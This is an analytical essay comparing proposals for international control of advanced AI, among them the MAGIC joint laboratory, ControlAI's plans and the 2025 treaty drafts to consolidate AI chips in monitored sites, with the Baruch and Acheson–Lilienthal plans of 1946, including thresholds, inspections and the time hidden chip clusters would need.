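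The consultants of 1946 had a milder version of this worry. They warned against "unnecessary concentration of functions in the Authority" and could name safe work to leave to states and firms, such as purifying radioactive materials. A general-purpose AI system is harder to divide this way, because the same model may help with both medical research and weapons design.

Concentrating development in one project also makes mistakes more damaging. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) considers a single project under one government's control and warns that, without enough caution and security, such a project could harm national security more than the status quo. An international project would also have to protect its secrets while employing staff from rival countries.

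Emery-Xu and colleagues offer three replies. One is that the monopoly might have no military forces with which to dominate the world, just as an international scientific agency would have had no means of delivering an atomic bomb. This is not very reassuring for advanced AI, which they describe as likely to transform many areas of life, whereas nuclear weapons transformed warfare and little else. An organisation with the best AI could gain power through the economy or cyberattacks without military forces.

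They have more hope for technical controls. Researchers are exploring whether a training run could require digital keys from several major powers, so that any one of them could block it. The United States and China might accept this more readily than control by a third party. If it worked, it would prevent the organisation from secretly training a new model, but it would not stop whoever controlled the organisation from misusing a model the powers had already approved. Countries without a key would have no protection.

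The third reply is to put the data centres somewhere vulnerable, so that any major power could threaten to destroy them with conventional weapons. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare this to Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is within reach of the leading powers. The threat could halt further development, but small states could not make it, and it would come too late if someone had already copied the weights.

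If these safeguards fail to convince governments, the monopoly also becomes harder to police. Finke argues that states are more likely to violate an AI agreement if it leaves them too little sovereignty. He is writing about limits on computing power, and a monopoly would require states to give up more sovereignty than those limits would. A government that feared the monopolist would have a strong reason to train its own model in secret. The consultants proposed international ownership in 1946 to remove that kind of motive.

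## How would a single multinational AGI laboratory work?

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed an international institution that would be the only laboratory in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would enforce a moratorium on such development everywhere else and share the benefits of MAGIC's research.

Hausenloy and colleagues want a monopoly mainly so that somebody can watch training and abort it, rather than to make inspection easier. They think that testing a model after its developer has built it, which many proposals for governing AI rely on, may be too late, because an advanced system might improve rapidly during training. They conclude that all such training must happen in one centralised facility. This does not follow, since a regulator with access to several companies' data centres could also watch a training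 run and stop it. A better reason for having one laboratory is that no competitor would be hurrying it, and much of the design depends on this.

Ian Hogarth, an investor who later chaired the British government's AI taskforce, had sketched something similar in an April 2023 *Financial Times* essay, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. He imagined an isolated and highly secure joint facility where experts would work on superintelligent systems. Attempts to build them anywhere else would be illegal, and nothing would leave the facility for commercial use until it was provably safe.

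### The right to train, and the moratorium

Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that only MAGIC should be allowed to carry out training runs above a set amount of computation, such as 10²⁴ FLOP. National regulators would monitor and audit runs above a lower threshold. Development of narrow systems, such as software that reads medical scans or detects fraud, could continue as before.

Governments would enforce the moratorium through cloud-computing companies, which rent out computing power and work with almost all AI developers. Each member state would order the companies in its territory to block any training run above the threshold, and members would verify one another's enforcement. Hausenloy and colleagues argue that this needs no new domestic monitoring, because cloud companies already track the size of training runs for business reasons. They expect enforcement to become harder as chips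 get cheaper and more powerful. Members would then have to keep a register of advanced chips and refuse to export them to countries that stayed out or broke the rules.

The weak point is that some of the largest cloud companies, including Google and Microsoft, also develop AI. They would be policing themselves.

The threshold is also out of date. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023), a set of recommendations for Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, described 10²⁴ FLOP as around the size of ChatGPT, and developers have since trained many larger models. Miotti's draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023), bans possessing and using models above the threshold as well as developing them. If states adopted it today with the original figure, they would have to withdraw products that people use every day. A higher figure would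 let private developers keep the kind of model that the 2023 papers proposed to reserve for MAGIC.

### Inside the laboratory

MAGIC's researchers would first try to build provably safe models about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading system in 2023. If they succeeded, they would slowly make the models more capable. If they could not prove a design safe, they would stop building and wait for a breakthrough.

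Hausenloy and colleagues admit that there is little empirical evidence for safer designs and that research on them could be slow. They also warn that if MAGIC found a way to get the same capability from a much smaller model, anyone who learned the method could apply it to the largest models and make them far more powerful. MAGIC would therefore have to vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states.

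The laboratory would be one of the most secure places on Earth. Its computers would have no connection to the internet, guards would patrol the site, and staff would work in separate groups so that few people knew the whole programme. Staff would undergo background checks, have their private lives monitored, sign secrecy agreements enforceable by imprisonment, and promise not to work on similar projects after they left. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a neutral location such as Singapore, which has technical expertise, political stability and good relations with both the United States and China.

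Miotti also wants MAGIC to maintain a "kill switch", an emergency procedure more than a device. Regulators would watch for signs of danger, raise an alarm, and order a developer or cloud company to halt a training run or withdraw a model. They would hold regular drills. In one that he describes, officials would have OpenAI take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

### Members, money and decisions

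A treaty would create MAGIC. The United States and China might sponsor it with an initial group of supporters, but they would have to commit early to letting every other country join. Hausenloy and colleagues want many countries in the moratorium, but membership would not give a country access to the most sensitive work. A small staff, chosen for expertise, security and international balance, would do the advanced research.

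Countries without access would still have reasons to join, including greater safety and a share of the benefits. The first benefits would probably be scientific, from narrow systems like AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. Sharing these would be fairly easy, because giving one more country the design of a drug costs almost nothing. Later, MAGIC's general-purpose systems might automate much of the economy. The profits would have to be divided, and Hausenloy and colleagues call for an equitable distribution but don't propose a formula.

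They leave other basic questions open too. Member states would support MAGIC collectively, but they specify no budget, scale of contributions or voting rule. They also explicitly set aside political feasibility and the laws that a ban would require. They suggest that the United States and a few other countries impose national moratoria, which would later become the basis for a treaty. Under Miotti's timetable, countries would consider the treaty at a second summit six months after the British one, and most of the major AI powers would have signed within a year. Those that refused would face sanctions and lose access to advanced chips. There was no treaty when that year ended in November 2024.

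### How close is MAGIC to the Atomic Development Authority?

| | Atomic Development Authority | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|
| What the body owns | Uranium and thorium, enrichment plants, plutonium reactors and stockpiles | Its own laboratory and the models it trains there |
| What stays national | Licensed power stations, small research reactors and radioactive tracers | Chips, data centres and all training below the threshold |
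| Who enforces | The ADA detects violations and states punish them, with no veto in Baruch's version | Member states, through cloud companies, export controls and checks on one another |
| Where facilities lie | Spread among countries | One site in a neutral country, or a small network |

MAGIC and the Baruch Plan's Atomic Development Authority would each have the sole right to do the most dangerous work. They differ most in what they would own, because MAGIC would leave the chips with companies and states. That is close to the arrangement the State Department's consultants rejected for uranium in 1946. Miotti would eventually give enforcement to an international agency, but that agency still wouldn't own the chips.

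The ADA's scattered plants would have limited what a government could gain by seizing one. MAGIC would have a single site, and a state that seized it could be the only one with the world's best models, at least until somebody else obtained a copy. A small neutral host is unlikely to seize the site, but it could do little to stop a great power from doing so.

Hausenloy and colleagues do not claim this resemblance themselves and never mention the Baruch Plan. They cite CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, an international fusion experiment, as examples of concentrating scientific resources. Their examples of cooperation are the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and a trade agreement on intellectual property that they credit with widening access to medicines. The only atomic project they cite is the Manhattan Project, as evidence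 that large organisations can keep secrets.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) groups proposals for an international AI monopoly with the Acheson–Lilienthal and Baruch plans of 1946, and predicts that they would face some of the same obstacles. A separate proposal for a joint laboratory, the *Global Public Benefit AI Lab*, calls the Baruch Plan its most appropriate inspiration.

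Two of the precedents for MAGIC are weaker than they look. The Montreal Protocol worked partly because industry had a substitute for the banned chemicals, whereas MAGIC would have to invent the safe alternative after the ban began. The Manhattan Project kept its purpose from the public even though about 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. But it failed to keep its designs from the Soviet Union, and MAGIC would most need to keep its work from foreign intelligence services.

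### From a joint laboratory to prohibition

Miotti later founded ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence. With three co-authors he published *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan in three phases. Countries would first adopt laws and policies to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. International institutions would then keep rivalry between states from undoing those measures. Finally, researchers would lay the scientific foundations for transformative AI under human control. The plan keeps MAGIC's basic idea in the form of an international laboratory called GUARD, but it puts prohibition first and gives it a fixed minimum length.

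*A Narrow Path* also describes who would make decisions, which the earlier design did not. In *The Narrow Path*, Wood (2024) quotes the plan's proposal for an Executive Board resembling the UN Security Council. Major states and supranational organisations would have permanent seats and vetoes, and a wider council would elect the other members by a two-thirds majority. At a webinar that Wood chaired, an audience member objected that vetoes would make it impossible to ensure wide compliance, and blamed the veto for the failure of 1946. Robert Whitfield, chair of the One World Trust's trustees, replied that states could agree much more quickly if they kept their vetoes. He suggested an initial treaty on those terms to stop development, followed by a "more robust Baruch style agreement" for the long term.

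Whitfield is probably right about speed. But the powers would also have to consent to the second treaty, and by then each would be giving up a veto it already had. Vetoes are a particular problem for limits on computation because the threshold has to keep falling, so a country that wanted the moratorium to weaken would only need to block each update.

ControlAI has in effect kept its call for a moratorium but stopped asking for an exception for MAGIC. Under its current plan, explained in *Designing the DIP*, countries would pass laws against developing superintelligence and an international agreement would enforce the ban. *Designing the DIP* refers back to *A Narrow Path* but does not include a joint laboratory. Miotti's recent posts promote bills to ban superintelligent AI. None of this amounts to a rejection of MAGIC, and a laboratory could still follow a successful ban.

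A practical argument for the change is that countries can pass bans one at a time, whereas a single world laboratory requires the main powers to agree at the start. ControlAI also criticises plans that leave superintelligence to a small group of trusted people. It directs this criticism at AI companies and their funders, but the same criticism applies to an exclusive laboratory with a few selected scientists, even if governments appointed them.

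### Later designs

Other writers still favour a joint project. *Towards a Global Agency for Governing Artificial General Intelligence* (Bullock, 2025) imagines a world with a single AGI under the control of a Global AGI Agency. The United Nations, the IEEE (a professional association of engineers) and a coalition of governments and companies would support the agency. Companies would therefore have a role in it, whereas MAGIC would mostly stop them from developing advanced AI. Bullock prefers an "Open Agency" design to an AI that acts as one unified agent, because it could be safer, more transparent and easier to control. The agency would also have mechanisms for democratic accountability. Bullock lists ten challenges to the proposal, including resistance from companies, the centralisation of power and the technical difficulty of the AI design.

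Two proposals from later in 2025 have narrower membership. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recommends a public-private project, led by the United States with its allies, to conduct frontier training runs, alongside an international agency and an agreement on secure chips. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) proposes that "bridge powers", countries other than the United States and China, pool their computing power and data. This would give them their own frontier developer but would not stop other developers, so the competition that MAGIC's designers wanted to eliminate would continue.

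Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, from January 2026, comes closer to the original idea. It tentatively calls an international AGI project the most desirable feasible way to govern the transition to superintelligence. The project would be easier to achieve than one led by the United Nations, would require fewer concessions to authoritarian countries and would be less exposed to deadlock in the Security Council. It would also have less legitimacy and be less likely to include China, which could lead to a race or a conflict. This is a serious drawback, because if China ran a rival project, the joint laboratory would face the same pressure to hurry that a monopoly was supposed to remove.

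### One laboratory's mistakes

With only one laboratory, a bad choice of research programme could go uncorrected, because nobody else would be trying anything different. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They therefore propose a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though they accept that this would make security and control harder.

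A laboratory without rivals can work slowly for a while, but the moratorium is likely to weaken with time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that better algorithms will probably let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. MAGIC would have to find a safe design before then, though it would have much more time than companies have now.

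A single laboratory could also fail everyone at once if its model weights were stolen. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cites a RAND finding that developers may be unable to protect model weights from determined states without government help. MAGIC would have that help from many governments, but they would include some that the others wanted to protect the weights from.

### Capture by a member state

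A neutral host and an international staff give MAGIC some protection against a takeover by one member. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes a stronger safeguard, adapted from Hendrycks and colleagues' Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. An international organisation would control computing resources, but every participating country could also monitor and halt dangerous AI development anywhere in the world. If one country captured the organisation, the others could still shut its projects down.

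Giving each country the power to halt the laboratory's work answers the objection better than a neutral location does, because it doesn't rely on the organisation's good behaviour. But each country could also halt legitimate research, by mistake or to win a concession on something else. A project with dozens of members might rarely finish a training run. Restricting the power to a few countries would reduce the disruption but leave the other countries unprotected.

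### The pull towards building

MAGIC's purpose is to learn how to control advanced AI, partly by building it. Hausenloy and colleagues expect MAGIC to attract the best scientists by offering cutting-edge research and exclusive access to resources, but people who join for those reasons may be slow to decide that the work should stop.

Miotti's draft treaty makes this worse by making one agency both developer and regulator. The agency would enforce the ban, study powerful AI and adjust the thresholds. It could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could safely build human-level AI and superintelligence, so it would be judging its own readiness. Member states would review the main threshold at a yearly conference in Geneva, but the draft does not specify how to resolve disagreements between the conference and the agency.

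The designers reply that MAGIC's mandate would put safety first and that it would have no competitors to tempt it to cut corners. *Taking control* would also require world leaders to see the evidence before MAGIC built more powerful systems. This would be an effective check only if the leaders could get a second opinion, but after some years of monopoly, most of the people who understood the systems would work for MAGIC or have worked there.

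A better remedy is to have one body build AI and another set the standards, though the laboratory's staff would still want to build. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* suggests a political council, a scientific commission, an agency to set and monitor standards, a joint laboratory, and a mechanism for settling disputes. The consultants of 1946 gave the ADA both jobs, but their plan did not depend on the ADA ever producing a better bomb. MAGIC is supposed to produce advanced AI eventually, so its staff would be under more pressure than the ADA's to declare success.

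### The companies' head start

Private companies already have the models, staff and data centres that MAGIC would need. When Hausenloy and colleagues proposed MAGIC, one expert estimated that probably about 30 organisations in the world could gather enough computing power to train a leading model. A group that small would be fairly easy to regulate, but its members would also be powerful opponents of a treaty that ended their main business.

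The designers answer that the moratorium would remove the competition and that scientists would follow the resources. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative offers some support for the idea that researchers could move. It reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries outside the United States and China, and argues that bridge powers could "call home" leading researchers if they offered an inspiring vision and enough money. It also believes that these countries could probably gather enough computing power for frontier models within a few years, but would need to invest much more to keep up.

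A moratorium would make it easier for the laboratory to catch up with the companies by pausing their work. But the companies' home governments would have to impose it against their own industry while it is ahead. Hausenloy and colleagues propose no compensation for the companies and no way to transfer their models to MAGIC. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* avoids the problem by leaving development with one or more companies, under government rules, and encouraging people around the world to buy shares in them. That would be much easier for the companies to accept, though it would not by itself stop them from racing one another.

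## How would a treaty to gather AI chips into monitored sites work?

States could also control AI chips instead of setting up a joint laboratory. A draft treaty to do this, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, is on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Under the draft, states would ban large training runs, find almost all their AI chips and gather them at sites open to foreign inspectors. People could go on using existing models. That November, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a revised version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), as do Yudkowsky and Soares.

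*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft by Miotti and Akash Wasil, was one of the few attempts to put such a ban into treaty language. Wasil then asked for follow-up work describing the limits on computing power in more detail. The 2025 drafts describe them at length and specify how many chips anyone may keep outside a monitored site.

### Finding and moving the chips

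The draft measures computing power against the H100, a data-centre chip made by the American company Nvidia that performs 990 trillion operations a second. Any set of AI chips with more combined computing power than 16 H100s is a "covered chip cluster". Chips form a set if they are in the same place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or share a job over a network. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would own a cluster. The book gives eight H100s as a clearly safe limit.

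Once the treaty is in force, each country has 120 days to find its clusters, list them and move them into facilities that it has declared to a new International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). The list gives the location, type and number of the chips, with serial numbers where possible, and the country must update it at least every 90 days. Inspectors should be able to reach any site from an international airport within 12 hours. If a country has too many sites to watch, the agency can require it to merge some. Countries must give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, and a broken chip counts as a working one until the agency certifies its destruction.

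Companies would keep their property. According to the notes on *Article V*, which requires chips to be consolidated, a large data centre could stay where it is and remain privately owned as long as its owner accepted monitoring. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely, much as cloud customers already do.

The agency would also track new chips from the factory to a declared site, and factories that it could not monitor would have to stop making them. Members could normally sell AI chips only to one another, which would give other countries a reason to join.

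### What the chips could do

The rules for training depend on the size of the run:

- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train a model without telling the agency.
- From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP, the country must report the run in advance, hand over the training code and give the agency's staff supervised access to the data. If the agency does not reply within 30 days, the run may go ahead, but the agency can extend the deadline as often as it likes.
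- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, training is illegal.
- For post-training, which means further training of an existing model, the ceiling is 10²³ FLOP.

The council that oversees the agency could make exceptions by a two-thirds vote, for example for medical technology or self-driving cars.

The ceiling is deliberately below what developers had already reached. Scher and colleagues, who keep these thresholds, estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and that 50 to 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Developers had published the weights of many of these models, and nobody can recall the copies. The lower ceiling on post-training is therefore meant to stop people from improving them much.

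The agency could check what the chips are doing with resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and power measurements, or by rerunning a declared job to see whether it gives the same result. It could also require slow cables between chips, because training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections than inference. If none of this gave enough assurance, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

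Inspectors would also not have to prove intent, because the draft counts any unauthorised run above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. The consultants of 1946 wanted an equally simple rule for uranium, under which any unauthorised mining would be a violation whatever its purpose.

### A council without a veto

The agency's Executive Council would have 15 members. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would each have a seat, and the other parties would elect ten members for two-year terms. *Article III* gives every member one vote and no member a veto. A simple majority could order a challenge inspection, which is a visit at short notice to a site that a country has not declared or is suspected of misusing. The country would have to open the site within 24 hours.

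The ten elected members could therefore outvote the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France together. In 1946 Baruch wanted to remove the veto so that it could not protect violators. The treaty goes much further, because the council would also adjust the technical rules. In an emergency the agency's director could lower the training ceiling immediately, and the change would lapse after 30 days unless a majority of the council approved it.

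Each party does, however, have a veto over amendments to the treaty, including changes to its voting rules. Any party can withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during that year it must give up its chip clusters and chip-making machines or make them permanently unusable.

The If Anyone Builds It draft allows enforcement without a vote. If there is credible evidence that any state, inside or outside the treaty, is trying to build superintelligence, a party may sabotage the project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The draft reserves these "Protective Actions" for a last resort, and the council reviews them afterwards.

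### What Scher and colleagues changed

Scher and colleagues keep the 16-chip limit and the 120 days, but replace the 15-member council with one that starts with two members, the United States and China. Both must agree to every decision, and each can veto the technical body that takes the ISIA's place. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement could work without these two countries, and that a small council could change the rules faster as AI changes.

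A great power seems much more likely to sign their version, but it reintroduces the problem Baruch complained about, because a challenge inspection needs the consent of both members. China could block an inspection of a Chinese site, and the United States could block an inspection of an American one. To compensate, each country would run its own verification programme and receive everything the technical body learned. Any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would also need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. This requirement is a good safeguard at declared sites but does little about undeclared ones, where challenge inspections would matter most.

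Smaller countries have less influence than under the first draft, which let each of them block an amendment. In this version, an amendment takes effect as soon as the two council members agree. Scher and colleagues still expect nearly all countries to join, because of American and Chinese influence and the threat of sanctions.

They also add an annual limit on chip production, so that no country can stockpile chips and then leave the treaty. Reported training runs could use only techniques on an approved list. The ban on research is narrower than in the first draft and explicitly permits work on particular applications such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery.

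In their appendix, Scher and colleagues describe six stages by which governments might reach the agreement. The United States and China would first promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on each other's power grids, hospitals and other vital systems. Later they would exchange confidential annual reports on their most consequential AI systems and announce large training runs in advance. Chip consolidation would come only in the fourth stage. Scher and colleagues published a shorter conference version of the paper in July 2026, and still wrote that the political will for the agreement did not exist.

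### How long would a hidden cluster need?

The 16-chip limit only makes sense together with the training ceiling of 10²⁴ operations. At 990 trillion operations a second each, 16 H100s perform 1.584 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would take 63 million seconds, or two years, to reach the ceiling if they never waited for data. In practice they wait a lot, and at 40 percent use the run would take five years. The notes on Article V also give two years, based on 50 percent use and a less precise number format that doubles the chips' speed. With that format and 40 percent use, the run would take two and a half years.

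With the training methods of 2025, a party that secretly broke the treaty would gain little. After years of hiding its work, it would have a weaker model than OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and which anyone can download.

The post-training ban has a more serious gap. Sixteen H100s, which the treaty lets people keep at home, can reach the ban's limit of 10²³ FLOP in 73 days at full use, or six months at 40 percent. Somebody could download a model already above the ceiling and break the ban with those chips. The notes give the time 16 chips would take to reach 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but not 10²³.

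Larger hidden clusters are much faster. The last column gives the dates by which Scher and colleagues expect authorities to have registered clusters of each size.

| H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP at full use | Time at 40 percent use | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | 7 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 2.9 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 29 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | 292 days | Day 100 |
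| 16 | 2 years | 5 years | Year 2 |

The authorities would find all but the largest clusters at about the time that a banned training run could finish. The 120-day deadline, by which owners should have reported their clusters, also looks optimistic, because Scher and colleagues allow two years to track down the smallest ones.

The more electricity a site uses, the easier it is to find. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need 70 megawatts before cooling, and the power lines show up in satellite images. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. Sixteen chips draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. At that size, the authorities would have to rely on sales records, informants and people who repair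 chips.

Sales records miss many chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. If 1,000 of those chips, one percent of the lower estimate, stayed hidden in one place, they could finish a banned run in 12 days at full use. Scher and colleagues therefore reject the easier plan of monitoring only new chips. New chips may soon outnumber old ones, but the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

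### What better algorithms would do to the limits

All these times assume that training methods do not improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, 16 H100s would need about eight months a year from now to match the capability that 10²⁴ FLOP produces today, 81 days two years from now and 27 days three years from now. In a little over four years, reaching that capability would take less than 10²² FLOP, so nobody would have to report the training run.

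The five-year estimate is therefore too reassuring. If methods kept improving, somebody with 16 chips at 40 percent use would finish soonest by waiting about a year and a half and then training for eleven months, which would take about half as long in total.

Progress can also come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation required by a factor of about seven, according to the same research. Another jump of that size would reduce two years on 16 chips to a little over three months.

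*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests lowering the threshold whenever a model reaches an established level of performance with less computation than before. This would keep the rule up to date, but inspectors would already struggle to find the small clusters that the present threshold covers.

Both treaty drafts try to stop the progress itself by banning research into more efficient training, better AI chips and methods for training across many scattered computers. Scher and colleagues admit that such bans are normally a bad idea. They think these are feasible because perhaps only 5,000 researchers at the leading companies do the work that matters, and hundreds of them may be critical. Governments would interview these researchers, track their employment and protect whistleblowers.

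Gathering chips into monitored sites might control research that requires thousands of them for a while, but it would be far less reliable for an idea that somebody can test on a few. By Scher and colleagues' higher estimate, tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. A ban on large training runs would encourage the most determined of them to look for methods that need less computing power.

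### Does the idea come from the Baruch Plan?

The If Anyone Builds It treaty does not mention Baruch or the Acheson–Lilienthal Report in its text or footnotes, and neither do Scher and colleagues in their notes on the precedents for each article of their draft. The footnotes to Article V of the If Anyone Builds It treaty cite the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and three sets of American–Soviet limits on missiles and missile defences from the 1970s and 1980s.

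Scher and colleagues draw on earlier treaties. As precedents for declaring chips, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose parties gave one another inventories of their largest warships, and START I, a 1991 treaty under which the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons. START I also kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites to make the missiles easier to monitor, and Article V of the proposed treaty keeps AI chips apart from other computers for the same reason. As precedents for inspection, they cite the 97 chemical weapons plants declared under the Chemical Weapons Convention and the more than 700 nuclear facilities that the IAEA monitors.

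In a talk that August, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) named the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol. The drafts' reference to 1946 is to a domestic law, the US Atomic Energy Act, which made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. Scher and colleagues use the act as a precedent for restricting AI research.

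Like the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, the 2025 drafts would control a dangerous technology through a scarce physical input, track that input from its source, and treat unauthorised work as a violation whatever its purpose. But the report would have transferred the input to an international owner, while the drafts leave the chips with states and companies and have inspectors check how they are used. That arrangement comes from the later nuclear treaties. Scher and colleagues compare their monitoring to the IAEA's checks on civilian nuclear material.

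The Atomic Development Authority would have spread out its plants so that other countries could match a country that broke the agreement. Under chip consolidation, each country would instead keep its own chips at a few known sites, where others could destroy them if it broke the agreement.

### Are chips like uranium?

Chips are easier than uranium to control at the source. Prospectors kept finding uranium in new places, whereas a few companies make most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors that go into AI chips, and two or three companies dominate the special memory they need. China's own supply chain is growing, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge, but new factories are large and hard to build in secret. Unlike uranium, chips also wear out or become outdated within a few years, so a hidden stock loses much of its value.

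The comparison is less favourable once the chips have left the factory. A bomb needs a minimum amount of uranium or plutonium, but chips have no such threshold. Someone with half as many chips can train the same model in about twice the time, so the 16-chip limit only slows a violation. The same chips can also be reused for further forbidden runs.

Physics also sets a minimum amount of material for a bomb, but no known law sets a comparable minimum for the computation needed for a dangerous AI system. Scher and colleagues point out that people learn from far less data than today's models do, which suggests that much more efficient methods exist. A treaty on chips could therefore stop preventing dangerous AI systems even if no one made, stole or hid any chips.

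These differences favour controlling the factories and make existing chips the weak part of the scheme. They are also a reason to act early, since each year there are more chips to find and each chip becomes more useful to a violator.

### Giving the chips to an international body

*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* (2026) proposes going beyond inspection. Under its Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, an International Organization Controlling Compute Resources (IOCCR) would control most of the world's frontier computing power. It would start with the largest existing data centres and gradually merge them into a few sites. Only the IOCCR could supervise research that used more than a set amount of computation. That threshold would fall as algorithms improved, bringing more research under its control.

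States would use the organisation's models on its computers, for purposes it had approved and could monitor. Quotas would divide the computing power more by population and need than by which country leads in AI now. The organisation would start with a strong executive, like that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of France, West Germany and four neighbours under common control after the Second World War. As trust grew, states would regain control of more of the chips.

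Having an international body run the computers is much closer to the Baruch Plan of 1946 than consolidating chips is, and the reasoning is similar. Inspectors can miss a great deal. The secret Soviet programme that violated the Biological Weapons Convention involved about 40,000 people, and Western intelligence badly underestimated its size until defectors revealed it. Rivals who fear such cheating may race in secret even if they have all signed the treaty. An international body that runs the computers also learns what people use them for, which a treaty limited to training would leave largely unmonitored.

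Members would keep the power to halt dangerous projects, an idea the proposal adapts from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). A minority of members, perhaps 30 percent, could together shut down computing facilities by remote control. Requiring that many to agree would stop one country from halting everyone's research on a whim. Countries with suitable missiles could still destroy a site by themselves, so the sites would be far from cities.

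Taking control of the chips would help most against a government that openly seized a data centre, because the organisation could cut off the government's access and members could disable the hardware. It would not help much against small hidden clusters, because the organisation can only take over chips that somebody has found. It would have to search for them just as the inspectors in the 2025 drafts would, and states would have to give up much more than under those drafts.

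### Could chips enforce the limits themselves?

Al Ramiah and colleagues would build much of the control into the hardware. A chip might stop working after a set amount of computation, need regular licence renewals to keep running, or block connections to chips outside an approved group. Governments would combine these controls with a worldwide chip register and limits on production. If the controls were reliable, they would reduce the need to move chips or send inspectors.

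*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) objects that international proposals of this kind depend on technical mechanisms that "do not yet exist at governance grade", including meters on the chips and cryptographic proof of what a training run did. Al Ramiah and colleagues agree that some of their mechanisms are not ready.

The objection is weaker against chip consolidation, which is proposed largely because the technology doesn't exist yet. Scher and colleagues accept an estimate that secure devices would take two to five years to develop. They think engineers could then fit them to existing chips within one or two years if governments already knew where the chips were. Until then, inspectors would have to be present or the chips would have to be turned off.

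A milder treaty would depend less on controlling hardware. *New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a 2025 proposal that would let developers exceed a computing threshold if they accepted strict oversight and audits. Such a treaty would be easier to sign, but it relies on auditors being able to recognise a dangerous model. Yudkowsky and Soares base their case for a ban on the belief that nobody can.

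### The costs Scher and colleagues accept

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement, which might last for decades, would give up useful AI, end the American lead, hurt the industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. The treaty would also affect people with no interest in superintelligence. The best gaming graphics cards are probably within a factor of ten of an H100, so a university or film studio with a hundred or so of them could have a cluster covered by the treaty.

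They also accept that a government could abuse the powers it gained to track researchers and computers. Their main reply is that without an agreement, one to ten people might control superintelligence, which would be worse. This is an odd argument from researchers who doubt that anyone could control it. Their suggestions of narrow legal powers, publicity and control by several countries are more persuasive. The revision is a little less intrusive than the first draft, which would have let the agency monitor researchers' whereabouts as well as their jobs.

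Military data centres are harder to accommodate. Scher and colleagues would let sensitive sites have fewer foreign visitors and more automatic monitoring, and they recognise that other countries might find this unfair. This arrangement would also make inspection lightest where a government could most easily hide a forbidden project.

### Breaking out, and existing models

A government could also break the agreement openly, since the chips would still be on its territory. With 100,000 H100s, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times the ceiling, in 12 days at full use or a month at 40 percent. Scher and colleagues admit that destroying the chips and the factories would be safer, because a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild. They leave both in place so that people can keep using AI, and rely on other governments to respond quickly to a violation. As a stronger safeguard,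 they mention installing devices in American and Chinese data centres that would let each country permanently shut down the other's chips, but they did not include this in the agreement's text.

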